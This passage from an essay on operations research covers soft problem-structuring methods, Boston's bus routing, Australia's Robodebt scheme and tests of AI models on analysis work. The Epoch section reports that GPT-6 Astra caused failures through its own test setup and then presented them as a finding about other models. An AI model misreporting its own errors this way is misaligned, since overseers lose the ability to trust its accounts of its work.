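Academic incentives are the weakest explanation for the closures. British courses were more practical than American ones, yet British groups closed as well. Government departments and private firms also recruited from the same programmes, including Pidd's own at Lancaster, but their groups fared very differently. A proper test would compare the training of staff in groups that closed and groups that survived, and Fildes and Ranyard's published findings don't include one. Thomas takes the opposite view, that the mathematics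 kept the profession alive. The success of airline pricing supports this, but British practitioners who made little use of the mathematics also survived.

Read's *Dual OR* offers another explanation: OR failed where it stayed tied to top-down planning and succeeded where it adapted to prices. The title refers to a property of linear programs. Suppose a region needs 500 megawatt-hours of electricity in the next hour. One power station can produce up to 300 at £20 each, and another up to 400 at £30. A central planner who minimises cost will order 300 from the first station and 200 from the second. Mathematicians call this cost minimisation the primal problem. The related dual problem yields a price, in this case £30. At that price, the first station's owner will choose to run at full capacity and the second's will be willing to supply the remaining 200, so the stations can produce the same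 output without a planner's orders.

Read's account explains both the break-up of groups in nationalised industries and the growth of pricing work, which none of the other explanations does alone. It explains the thriving groups in government departments less well. Read believes that government shifted towards prices as business did, but *Dual OR* would need to show that the departments with thriving OR groups were the ones that had shifted.

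Within technocratic OR, central groups of in-house experts certainly declined from the 1970s to the 1990s, both in large American companies and in British companies and nationalised industries. For Britain, it is fairly safe to say that economic and organisational pressure did more to close these groups than bad relations with clients. For America, the evidence about causes is thinner, consisting of little more than the timing of the recessions. Whether contact with the wider public made any difference is unknown, because researchers asked only analysts and their clients why groups had closed, not the people affected by the decisions.

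## Soft methods: how they work and how well

At the 1978 conference where Ackoff declared operations research dead, he gave a second lecture on how to revive it. Pidd recounts that Ackoff wanted analysts to help organisations design the future they wanted, by planning with people instead of for them. Other critics, mostly in Britain, were already developing similar approaches. Their soft methods, also called soft OR or problem structuring methods, are structured, mostly non-mathematical procedures that help a group formulate a problem.

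An analyst who uses a soft method works with several people who see the situation differently. They build a model together, typically a diagram that everyone in the room can read, with the analyst as facilitator. In optimisation, the analyst usually works for one decision-maker, settles on one objective and comes back with an answer. Petropoulos and colleagues describe the aim of soft methods as exploration, learning and commitment, rather than optimisation or prediction. Practitioners turned to these methods because they kept meeting clients who could not agree on an objective. They also hoped that people who had helped to build a model would be more willing to act on it than people who had only received a report.

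### Ackoff's clean slate

Ackoff called his remedy interactive planning, and he called its central step idealised design. The idea came from a meeting at which the head of Bell Laboratories announced, "Gentlemen, the telephone system of the United States was destroyed last night." In *The Birth of an Idea*, Ackoff describes the experience as proof that people plan better if they start from what they want and work backwards. Otherwise they rule out good ideas because of obstacles that may be imaginary.

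Ackoff (2001), in *A Brief Guide to Interactive Planning and Idealized Design*, sets out six phases, which usually overlap:

1. The planners describe how the organisation works now and what holds it back. They then write a scenario of how it would eventually destroy itself if it did not change.
2. They imagine that the organisation vanished last night while its surroundings stayed the same, and design the one they would most like to have today.
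3. They choose ways to narrow the gap between the design and the scenario.
4. They work out what money, people and equipment this will take.
5. They decide who will do what, and when.
6. They check whether the changes are having the expected results, and correct them if not.

The design may use only existing technology, and the new organisation must be able to survive in present conditions, learn and adapt, but the planners need not yet know how to create it. With the two fire stations, a group designing from scratch might put one new station between the two districts, an option that the question "which station should we close?" leaves out. The city might be unable to afford it, but the group would at least have identified the obstacle.

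Ackoff wanted design decisions made by consensus, meaning that everyone agrees something is worth doing, though not necessarily that it is the best option. If the members cannot agree, they look for a test whose result all of them will accept. If that fails, each member states a position, the manager in charge reveals his or her own preference, and the members then state their final positions knowing what the manager wants. The manager has to give way only if all the others agree with one another. Suppose the manager is a fire chief who wants to close station B. If one member agrees and the other four want to keep it open, the chief's choice goes into the design, even though four of the six people oppose it.

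Ackoff's earlier article, *Idealized Design* (1993), had called for all stakeholders or their representatives to take part in reaching a consensus. Under the later procedure, planners send the finished design to stakeholders who took no part, and explain any refusal to adopt their suggestions. This is more than many organisations do, but those stakeholders are commenting on someone else's design. By 2000, Pidd heard little of anyone using interactive planning, at least under that name, whereas British practitioners and academics had taken up several other soft methods.

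### Soft systems methodology

Peter Checkland developed soft systems methodology, the best known of these methods, at Lancaster University after conventional systems engineering had failed. Gwilym Jenkins had founded Britain's first university systems department there in the mid-1960s, and its staff worked on problems inside real organisations. At first they tried to identify a system, name its objectives and design it to meet them, as systems engineers do. Checkland (2000) recalls in *Soft Systems Methodology* that the situations they met were always too complex for this approach. Managers had trouble saying what the system was or what its objectives were, and that was usually part of the reason they had a problem.

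An early client was a director of the British Aircraft Corporation who wanted to improve the Concorde project. It did not occur to Checkland and a colleague to treat Concorde as anything other than an engineering project. But Britain was trying to join the European Common Market when it agreed to build the aircraft, and President de Gaulle of France made the project a test of British sincerity. Someone who sees Concorde as an aircraft and someone who sees it as a diplomatic commitment will judge the same rise in costs differently.

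Soft systems methodology (SSM) therefore starts from several views of a situation. Checkland came to dislike presenting it as a fixed sequence, but a beginner would go through it roughly as follows:

1. The group finds out about the situation. It draws a "rich picture" of the people involved and their concerns, lists everyone who might plausibly own the problem, and asks what gives people influence there.
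2. It writes several root definitions. Each describes one purposeful activity from a declared point of view, often in the form "do P by Q in order to help achieve R".
3. It turns each definition into a conceptual model, a diagram of the activities that the definition logically requires. Checkland recommends between five and nine, plus others to monitor the results, and thinks a model should take about 20 minutes.
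4. It compares the models with what happens now, usually by filling in a chart. Does anyone carry out this activity? How, and how well?
5. It debates possible changes and looks for an accommodation, meaning a course of action that people can live with even though they still disagree.

A group uses a conceptual model to raise questions about the organisation, not to describe it, so the model only has to follow from its root definition. An analyst who models a factory, by contrast, has to show that the model reproduces the factory's actual output before anyone should trust it. In a petrochemical company, for example, Checkland's team modelled "a system to innovate" that matched none of the existing departments. Research, production and marketing each carried out some of the activities in the model, and nobody carried out the others. A model of the research department alone would not have shown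 this.

### The fire-station dispute in CATWOE

Users of SSM check that a root definition is complete by going through a list with the initials CATWOE. Pidd defines the customers on this list as the immediate beneficiaries or victims of an activity, and the owner as whoever has the power to close it down. He tried the list on his own professional society and produced five different definitions of the society, from an "exclusive sect" that defends OR against the unorthodox to "evangelists" who spread its use.

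In the fire-station case, the chief's root definition might be "bring the fire service within its budget by closing the station whose loss adds the least total delay, in order to keep protecting the whole city". Residents of district B might write "protect every home by keeping a crew within a few minutes of it, so that people can live safely anywhere in the city".

| | Fire chief | Residents of district B |
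|---|---|---|
| Customers | Everyone in the city who may need an engine | Families in B, who would wait longest |
| Actors, who carry out the activity | Fire crews and dispatchers | Fire crews, but also landlords and building inspectors |
| Transformation, the change the activity brings about | A fire service over budget becomes one within budget | Homes with doubtful protection become homes with reliable protection |
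| Worldview (in German, *Weltanschauung*) | A minute of delay matters equally wherever it falls | No district should face a dangerous wait to save others a minute |
| Owner | The city council | The city council |
| Environment, the limits taken as given | The budget and the instruction to close one station | The age of the houses and the distance to station A |

The two worldviews lead to the two objectives in the original example, total added delay and the longest response time. An analyst given only one of them could now see that it expresses a view about fairness, and whose view it is.

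The last row shows a second disagreement. The chief takes the instruction to close a station as given, while the residents don't mention it, because they see it as another decision the council could change. The chief and the residents could therefore argue about response times without reaching agreement. Only the council can settle whether a station has to close at all, so someone from the council needs to take part in the discussion.

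The residents also list landlords and inspectors as actors, which suggests measures such as fitting alarms or enforcing building rules. But neither column mentions the families near station A, who would wait a minute longer on each of their 1,000 calls a year if the residents of B got what they want. The group needs a third definition from these families, and it won't get one by filling in the CATWOE list unless somebody thinks to ask for it.

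A conceptual model based on the residents' definition would include setting a longest acceptable wait, finding the homes that exceed it, choosing ways to protect them, and then measuring response times in each district. Suppose the department now publishes only a citywide average. Comparing this model with current practice would show that nobody measures response times by district, so the council might not notice if waits in B grew from eight minutes to ten. Measuring them would be worthwhile whichever station closes.

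The group might then reach an accommodation. The council could close B on condition that the department publishes figures for each district, pays for alarms in B and keeps the building for two years in case calls increase. The chief would still judge the plan by total delay, and the residents by the longest wait. A perceptive analyst might have suggested the same conditions without CATWOE, but the exercise makes it harder to overlook a disagreement about what can be changed.

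### Cognitive mapping

Colin Eden, working first at the University of Bath, began with individuals. His method, Strategic Options Development and Analysis (SODA), rests on the psychologist George Kelly's theory that people make sense of the world through contrasts. The facilitator interviews each member of the group separately and draws a cognitive map of what that person says. Ackermann, Eden and Cropper (1993), in *Getting Started with Cognitive Mapping*, explain how:

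1. Break the account into phrases of no more than 10 to 12 words, and keep the speaker's own language.
2. Add a contrast where it makes the meaning clearer, by asking "rather than what?"
3. Join the phrases with arrows that mean "may lead to".
4. Put goals at the top, broad strategic directions below them and detailed options at the bottom.
5. Show the map to the speaker and correct it.

Their example is a manager who must arrange offices for the north of England. One phrase on the map reads "centralise our service at Leeds ... open local offices", where the dots stand for "rather than". Local offices may improve service but also raise administration costs, and too many may lead to clients being treated inconsistently. The manager expects running costs to decide the matter, but the map also includes better service as a goal. The manager is unsure how serious the risk of inconsistency is,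 and mentions local offices elsewhere whose experience might help. The map brings together remarks that were scattered through the interview, so a reader can see at once which ones bear on the choice.

Contrasts matter because people can use the same words and mean different things. A fire chief may say "close station B rather than overspend", and a council member may say "close station B rather than cut every crew a little". Both favour closing the station, but a grant from central government would address only the chief's concern.

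The facilitator then merges the individual maps into a group map. According to the Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Options Development and Analysis (SODA)*, software can help combine them and show where people agree and disagree. Two facilitators normally run the process, one attending mainly to the content and the other to how the group is working. The group map leaves out names, so members can judge an idea without knowing whether it came from the director or the newest recruit. Anonymity is limited in a small group, because the facilitator keeps people's own wording and colleagues may recognise it.

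Ackermann and her colleagues say that no map is definitive and that different mappers will produce different maps of the same interview. Checking the map with the speaker reduces the risk of misrepresenting that person. No one can check the merged map in a similar way, because the facilitator has to decide which phrases from different people mean the same thing, and each speaker can confirm only what he or she meant.

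### The strategic choice approach

John Friend's strategic choice approach deals more directly with what to decide now and what to leave until later. Friend and his colleagues developed it from the 1960s onwards at the Institute for Operational Research, mainly through work with local authorities and town planners. Hobbs (2023), in *The Strategic Choice Approach in shaping public policies*, describes four kinds of work, between which a group moves back and forth:

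- In shaping, the group lists the decisions it faces and chooses which to concentrate on.
- In designing, it lists the options for each decision and works out which can go together.
- In comparing, it considers the likely effects and how much people care about them.
- In choosing, it decides what to do about the main uncertainties and which commitments to make now.

Suppose the fire-station group picks three linked decisions: whether to close A or B, whether to keep full or reduced crews at the remaining station, and whether to share engines with the next town. Two options for each decision give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. If the group rules out reduced crews without shared engines, six remain. If it had treated the closure as a separate question, it would have had only two options to compare.

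Friend's most useful idea was to sort uncertainties by what would reduce them. Uncertainty about evidence, such as whether the records overstate calls in B, needs investigation. Uncertainty about values, such as whether to minimise the total delay or the longest wait, needs a political decision. Uncertainty about related choices, such as whether the next town will lend an engine, needs negotiation with whoever makes those choices. A technocratic analyst is likely to respond to all three by seeking more data.

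The group ends with a "progress package" instead of a complete plan. The package might include an audit of the call records within two months, talks with the next town and a request for the council to rule on the longest acceptable wait. It might also postpone the sale of either building, so that the council can still change its mind. Hobbs cites an early trial on Teesside, in north-east England, where a local planner valued the approach because it allowed for an uncertain future and so favoured flexible decisions. But delay has drawbacks too, and if the city is running out of money, a package made up mostly of audits and talks may be a way of avoiding the choice.

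Friend's approach, strategic choice, also answers a common complaint that soft methods do not necessarily lead to practical solutions, especially unconventional ones. *Integrating problem structuring methods with formal design theory* (2024), a study of water management in Tunisia, makes this complaint but names strategic choice as an exception. The study proposes combining cognitive maps with a formal procedure for generating new options, since people who understand a dispute better may still have nothing new to suggest.

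### Consultation, polling and several objectives

Public bodies often describe any contact with the public as participation, but soft methods differ from the usual forms in what people can change. In a consultation, officials publish a proposal and invite comments. Residents of B can object to the closure, but officials have already framed the question and decide which comments count. Ackoff's practice of circulating a finished design for comment is consultation, even though it comes at the end of a soft process.

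Opinion pollsters ask many people the same fixed question and count their answers. If the city asked which station to close, it would learn which closure was less unpopular, but not that some respondents wanted shared engines instead. Respondents also don't hear one another's reasons. But a well-drawn sample represents the city far better than a dozen people at a workshop. A city could sensibly use a workshop to develop the options and a poll to learn how many people support each one.

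Optimisation with several objectives comes closer to a soft method, because an analyst who reports total delay and longest wait separately makes the trade-off between them visible. But the analyst still decides which objectives and options go into the model, whereas users of a soft method would debate those choices. They may well want the calculation once they have finished debating.

### What practitioners report

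John Mingers and Taylor probably published the first survey of how practitioners used soft methods. INFORMS's *Taming Hard Problems with Soft O.R* (2009), an appeal to American readers of the magazine *OR/MS Today*, gives the results. More than 90 users of SSM replied, of whom 66 per cent had used it more than once and 63 per cent rated their success with it as good or very good. An Australian repeat of the survey had similar results. The benefit users mentioned most often was a coherent structure for managing the project and dealing with its complexity.

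These figures show that SSM had a body of repeat users, which cannot be said of Ackoff's interactive planning. They do not show how often SSM works, because people who liked the method had more reason to answer a questionnaire about it. If satisfied users were twice as likely to reply as the others, 63 per cent satisfaction among respondents would mean only about 46 per cent among all users.

The survey also asked only the analysts, not their clients or the people affected by the decisions. A coherent structure helps the person running a project, but it may make no difference to a family waiting for a fire engine. Even client satisfaction would be weak evidence of a good decision, because a group can enjoy a workshop and reach agreement while relying on a wrong count of emergency calls. A workshop that forces people to face a real conflict may be useful even if they all dislike it.

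Many cases have been published. A review mentioned in the INFORMS appeal found more than 110 papers on SSM alone, and *Surveying applications of Strategic Options Development and Analysis (SODA)* (Abuabara and Paucar-Caceres, 2020) covers three decades of work with Eden's method. But many projects are never published, and consultants have little incentive to write up the ones that went badly. The appeal uses three cases to argue that soft methods sometimes work better than traditional OR: children's services in Salford, a polluted river in Chennai and crowd safety at London's Notting Hill Carnival. It explains convincingly why each was a mess. In Salford, for instance, the agencies hadn't agreed on what the "service specification" they had to produce was. But the appeal doesn't report whether the services, the river or the carnival improved, so the cases show that soft methods were needed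 without showing that they worked.

A fair test would randomly assign many similar disputes to either a soft method or an ordinary meeting of the same length with a good chair. Researchers could then compare how many options each group considered, whether anyone carried out the decision, and what the people affected thought of it a year later. Without the ordinary meetings, nobody can tell whether the maps and checklists made the difference or whether putting the right people in a room for a day was enough. Group model building, a related method in which participants build a simulation together, needs the same comparison, but researchers can also check the simulation's forecasts against later events.

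Some of the methods' founders doubted that this kind of measurement makes sense. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, Checkland and his co-author Jim Scholes argued in 1990 that measuring a method's value is unlikely to be meaningful when every situation is unique. Nobody can rerun a decision to close a fire station with a different workshop, but patients are unique too, and medical researchers still learn from trials because random assignment tends to even out the differences between groups. The practical obstacle is that a trial of soft methods needs many comparable disputes and the consent of the people in charge of them.

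### A conference that ignored its agenda

Checkland describes a small failure, although he presents it as a success. At a one-day conference on mergers in Britain's National Health Service, the participants heard talks in the morning and then split into groups. Each group's chair had a written agenda meant to produce comparable answers, but the groups ignored it and told one another anecdotes. Checkland and two others, who had been going from group to group, had only a half-hour tea break before the closing session.

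They sketched a simple model of how the health service turns public money into services, added five points based on their impressions of the discussions, and used the result to structure the closing session. Delegates said afterwards that the day had been coherent. Checkland sees the episode as an example of how someone who has absorbed SSM can use it quickly, without going through the stages.

The rescue was impressive, but the participatory part of the plan had failed, because three facilitators built the model and the participants saw it only when it was finished. The good feedback shows that people liked the summary, not that the groups would have chosen the same five points. A facilitator with a preferred conclusion could have built the model the same way and received equally good feedback. This hardly matters at a conference, but it would matter a great deal if a city used the same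 process and then announced that residents had agreed to close a station.

### The facilitator, the findings and the powerful

The tea-break model is also hard to defend by Checkland's own standard for research. He accepts that findings about human situations cannot be repeatable like physics experiments, but he thinks plausibility alone is too weak a test. He proposes that findings be "recoverable", meaning that researchers declare their ideas and procedure at the start so that outsiders can follow the work and see where they disagree. Checkland admits that he could not have written the root definitions for the conference until afterwards. A facilitator who keeps the early maps, the rejected definitions and a record of who objected meets the standard much better, with little extra work.

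Recoverability lets outsiders check the reasoning, but not whether the method helps. Checkland holds that no method can lead to improvement by itself, since the result depends on the user, the method and the situation together. He dismisses critics who call SSM "managerialist" or "authoritarian" because he thinks it can be any of these things, depending on who uses it. This is a reasonable warning against judging a method by one bad workshop, but applied consistently, it also means that good workshops can't be credited to SSM.

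Checkland summarises research by Atkinson, which found that users of SSM differed a great deal. In one of the three studies Atkinson examined, SSM was treated as the consultant's expertise and not necessarily shared with the client. In such a case the client again relies on an expert, though one with different techniques. Others have tried to set minimum rules for what counts as SSM. These rules can exclude someone who merely draws a rich picture, but they cannot make a facilitator fair or perceptive. An AI facilitator would raise the same difficulty.

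The most serious objection is that an organisation's power structure distorts soft discussion as well as technical analysis, an argument *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) attributes to critical theorists. Employees may avoid contradicting a manager who controls their promotion. Residents may settle for alarms because they believe the council will close their station whatever they say. An accommodation has to be feasible, and powerful people can make a proposal infeasible by refusing it, so the search for one tends to favour them. The workshop may then do harm, because the council can say the residents took part and agreed. New York's administration presented its fire closures as a technical matter, and a soft process could have let it present them as the community's own choice.

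SSM does include a way to discuss power, which Checkland calls Analysis Three. Its users ask what a person needs to get things done in the organisation, such as a senior post, technical knowledge, charm or long service. Checkland warns that this takes tact and that people in many organisations lack the confidence to discuss it openly. The groups that most need the analysis are therefore the least likely to manage it. SODA's anonymous maps help people to speak but don't give them a say in the decision.

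Friend's answer was to pay attention to who takes part. According to Hobbs, Friend distinguished the sponsors of a project and the experts who work on it from its "hosts", who include community representatives and advocates for marginalised groups. The hosts' participation is necessary, but residents would be in a stronger position if they could also choose their own adviser, add options to the list and publish a dissent alongside the group's conclusions. They should know before they begin which decisions are still open. If the council has already sold the building, for example, officials should say so at a public briefing instead of holding a workshop.

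*What is a Systems Approach?* replies that the critical theorists have mostly criticised other methods instead of offering a practical alternative, and that people have mostly found SSM useful. The first point doesn't answer the criticism, which can be right even if the critics have no alternative. A better reply is that optimisation is at least as exposed to power, because the paying client can set the objective without anyone else knowing. A soft process is an improvement if it reveals the choice of objective to people who can contest it. People who can't contest it may be better off refusing to take part and keeping their right to object.

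### Why Britain and not the United States

Most of the main soft methods came from British institutions that brought researchers into regular contact with organisations. Pidd traces part of this to early British conferences on OR and the social sciences. The first conference led the Operational Research Society and the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a social research body, to set up the institute where Friend worked. At Lancaster, Jenkins had the support of a manager at the chemical company ICI, who wanted universities and outside organisations to work together. Researchers at these institutions could build a career on a method that worked with clients, even if it contained no new mathematics.

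The 2009 appeal in *OR/MS Today* said that soft methods had become an accepted part of OR almost everywhere except the United States. It blamed much the same academic incentives as earlier critics had. Promotion depended on mathematical papers, so students never encountered soft methods, and practitioners kept to problems they already knew how to solve. The appeal asked the journals *Operations Research* and *Management Science* to start welcoming papers on soft methods, and INFORMS to recognise the methods officially.

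One answer, which the appeal anticipates, is that Americans tackled messy problems under other names. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, decision-makers compare criteria and options, and a calculation turns their judgements into a single set of scores. The appeal objects that this forces vague preferences into numbers and combines differences that a soft method keeps apart. It is much more favourable to Ralph Keeney's value-focused thinking, in which analysts hold workshops to draw out stakeholders' aims before looking at options. It finds the hallmarks of soft OR in this approach and questions only why Americans did not also use methods that others had already tested. If Keeney's approach counts as soft OR, the American neglect was partly a difference in labels.

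Another answer, which Pidd mentions but thinks too simple, is that soft methods merely write down what intelligent analysts have always done. Recent research cited by Petropoulos and colleagues gives this view some support, because it found the beginnings of problem structuring in the work of OR's founders. Blackett's scientists did not need CATWOE to ask what the commanders were trying to achieve, but they worked beside those commanders every day and shared their aim of winning the war. A consultant who has two days with a divided council may need a procedure to learn what the wartime scientists could pick up in conversation.

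The appeal's account of academic incentives is plausible, but it comes from an advocate and gives no figures for American use of soft methods. It was also too optimistic about the rest of the world. The title of a 2021 report to Britain's heads of OR and analytics, "Reinvigorating Soft OR for Practitioners", suggests that the methods were not flourishing there. Hobbs, who had worked with Friend for years, wrote of practitioners who had seen the promise of such methods but had not been able to use them openly. She agreed with a reader that Friend's approach might be too threatening for British politicians to welcome. However, the 2021 specification for Britain's degree apprenticeship in operational research requires knowledge of problem structuring, so analysts who train that way should at least know how to run a workshop if a client agrees to one.

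## Handing analysis and individual decisions to machines

Soft methods need a facilitator with time to ask people what the problem is. Organisations now give much of the analyst's work to software, which can solve a problem that is already defined, define the problem itself, or act on the result.

A council that asks a program which fire station to close, and tells it to minimise the total minutes added to response times, has already formulated the problem. Residents can complain to the council about that objective if they know what it was. If the council instead asks an AI system how to save money on fire cover, the system may choose both the objective and the options. Councillors can question those choices if the system lists them, but residents may never learn that there were alternatives. When software applies a rule to individual cases, officials have usually formulated the problem long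 before, when they wrote the rule. People can appeal against their own result, but the appeal may never lead anyone to review the rule.

Alderson (2026), in *The Future of Operations Analysis in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, sorts military analysis in a similar way. The first kind is a one-off study, such as one for an executive on whether warships should escort merchant vessels in a South China Sea conflict. The second is a reusable tool, such as one that a flight school's analysts use for scheduling. The third is a production system, which might feed satellite images into readiness assessments every day. A bad formulation spoils one decision in a one-off study, but in a production system it spoils every case until someone notices.

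### Boston's school buses

In 2017 Boston's school district, which was spending more than $100 million a year on transport, held a competition for better bus routes. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won with a method they describe in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019). Their program produced several route plans for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides. It then chose one plan per school so that a bus could finish at one school and go on to the next. The aim was to use as few buses as possible within limits on capacity, riding time and the walk to the stop. The district adopted the routes, ran 50 fewer buses and saved about $5 million a year.

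The team also worked on start times, which determine how often a district can reuse a bus. A district that needs 300 bus runs each morning needs 300 buses if all its schools start together, but only 100 if they start in three equal waves, because each bus can then make three runs. If the district moves its high schools out of the first wave, it must move other schools into that wave or pay for more buses.

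Doctors had long argued that early starts harm teenagers' health, and in December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a policy favouring later starts for them. The MIT team calculated that the new timetable would raise the share of high-school pupils starting after 8 a.m. from 27 to 94 per cent and cut the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33 to 15 per cent. But most schools would have to change their hours, and some elementary schools would start at 7.15 and finish early in the afternoon.

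Parents protested at public meetings and signed petitions. Many would have to find afternoon childcare or change their working hours, and civil rights groups argued that this would be hardest for low-income parents with inflexible jobs. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable before the end of the month, but the district kept the new bus routes.

People drew different lessons. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, argued in the *Boston Globe* that the algorithm had done what officials asked, and blamed the officials' choices and the lack of public involvement. Ito viewed the model more favourably in *Wired* in 2018, after meeting two of its builders. Supporters of the plan replied that the old timetable had favoured whiter and wealthier families, who were now defending an advantage. A third explanation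 is that people resist any change that disrupts so many households at once, even when the result is fair.

These explanations are compatible, and the protests alone don't show how much each contributed. But the same team used similar mathematics for the bus routes, which survived, and the start times, which did not, so distrust of algorithms cannot be the main reason for the different outcomes. Nearly everyone wanted the same bus service for less money. Changing start times meant trading off teenagers' sleep against younger children's afternoons and parents' jobs, and the district had settled that trade-off before most families saw what it meant for their own school. It had consulted families beforehand, but someone who supports later starts for teenagers in a survey has not agreed to collect a six-year-old in the early afternoon. The district could have published several timetables, with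 their costs, before choosing one. Some families would still have been worse off, but they would have known which alternatives the district had rejected and could have argued for paying for more buses.

### Robodebt

In Boston, people saw the result before it took effect and stopped it. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, people mostly had to object one at a time, after the government had told them they owed money.

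Australia pays several welfare benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The tax office records income for the whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used computers to compare the two sets of records. If they differed and the recipient did not supply acceptable evidence, such as old payslips, the department could divide the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculate a debt from the average.

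A simplified case shows how averaging creates a false debt. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the next 13, and correctly receives A$500 in each.

- Her income for the year is 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000, an average of 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.
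- With earnings of A$1,000, the benefit would fall by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450, to A$50.
- Averaging therefore produces an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$5,850 in all.

She owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for some people, such as a part-time worker who claims all year and earns between A$400 and A$800 every fortnight. Each extra dollar in that range reduces the benefit by 50 cents, so only total earnings for the year matter. The errors affect people with irregular work or a spell of unemployment, whom a welfare system exists to help.

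Staff had previously investigated discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers for records, and handled about 20,000 cases a year. At its peak, the automated scheme started about 20,000 a week. In June 2021, the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action against the scheme and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it.

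The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averaged income in this way did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet the next year indicated that no new law was needed. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior managers in detail that the scheme was producing false debts. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the department didn't appeal and continued the scheme. Officials also misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating complaints. In 2018 an outside law firm gave draft advice that the practice was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft.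 The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case.

The commission also took evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

The scheme needed no advanced software, and the computer correctly solved the problem it was given, a division and a subtraction. Officials had made the harmful choices earlier, when they treated an average as proof and required recipients to disprove it. Better contact between analysts and clients would not have helped, because the people running the scheme had received the warnings. The scheme lasted because those officials could ignore objections, and because a successful appeal cancelled one debt but left the method in place. Agencies can now use AI to write such rules as well as to apply them.

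### From a written description to a model

In Boston and Australia, people formulated the problem. Researchers are now training language models to do part of that job by turning a written description of the problem into variables, an objective and constraints, and then into code for an ordinary solver.

An early benchmark, NL4Opt, came from a 2022 competition and contains about 1,100 short word problems. A typical one gives a factory's profit on each product and its supplies of labour and material, and the system must find the most profitable plan. Researchers usually test a system by running its code and comparing the result with a reference answer. *ORLM* (Huang, Tang et al., 2024) reported that its best model solved 85.7 per cent of the NL4Opt problems but only 38 per cent of IndustryOR, a harder set drawn from industrial cases. By 2025 several systems exceeded 90 per cent on NL4Opt. General-purpose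 models have improved greatly since, so the gap between the two benchmarks is better evidence of which descriptions are hard than of what current systems can do.

The reference answers are not always right either. A 2025 survey by Xiao and colleagues, *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, found high error rates in several widely used benchmarks. Researchers can correct wrong answers, but questions with more than one reasonable answer are harder to handle.

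A benchmark question about the two fire stations would have to specify an objective, such as total added minutes, and the reference answer would then be 800, from closing B. A system that minimised the longest response would close A instead, return 5 and fail. A system that asked the user which measure the council preferred would also fail, although a good analyst would ask the same question. Automatic marking therefore requires the question writer to choose the objective in advance, which is the part of the job that people dispute.

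A fairer test would leave the objective out of some problem descriptions. Graders could then check whether the system noticed the gap, asked about it, or solved the problem under each plausible objective and reported whether the recommendation changed. People would have to judge which objectives were plausible, and any disagreement among them would be useful information about the case.

Alderson favours optimisation over language models because a solver can guarantee that its solution is the best and can report that a problem has no solution, whereas a language model on its own gives no guarantee. If a language model writes code for a solver, the solver's guarantee still applies, but it covers only the optimisation model as written. A solver could have certified either closure as optimal, depending on its objective.

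### How well AI does open-ended analysis

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own work. In the October round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, and made one attempt without human help.

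In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff marked AI models' work by the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65 per cent each, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own setup had caused them.

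Six newer models took the tests in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none reached the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

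Two of these habits matter a great deal for problem formulation. Analysts often discover that they have the wrong question only when they see a first answer, so a system that stops at that answer will miss the mistake. And if a model rates its own work above better human work, asking it to check its own formulation, or to choose between its version and a critic's, is a weak safeguard.

Other tests are consistent with this. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work and found the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. Artificial Analysis, another testing group, built longer projects from thousands of scattered messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model at the time,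 Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3 per cent of 91 tasks. A model can score this low while meeting most of the criteria. If a task has 20 criteria and a model has an independent 85 per cent chance of meeting each, it will meet all of them about 4 per cent of the time (0.85 to the power of 20). Still, missing one criterion can be enough to ruin an analysis.

Epoch tested a few tasks from one organisation, and its own staff set the standard. The test also banned human help, which made it harder than ordinary use, where a colleague might have spotted the faulty experiment in minutes. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and now partly automates that work. Models may well reach the employee standard on more of these tasks soon. A model that did so could choose a sensible objective, but people with a stake in the decision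 could still reasonably prefer another.

### What happens to the analysts

If AI does the well-defined work first, it will take over what junior analysts do. Alderson, who chairs the operations research department at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes three stages of an analyst's career. A junior analyst solves a clear problem they are given, a mid-level analyst is given a vague goal and has to define the problem, and a senior analyst faces chaos and has to work out what matters. He quotes Wayne Hughes, a naval captain and analyst, who advised spending a third of the available time on defining the problem and another third on the analysis.

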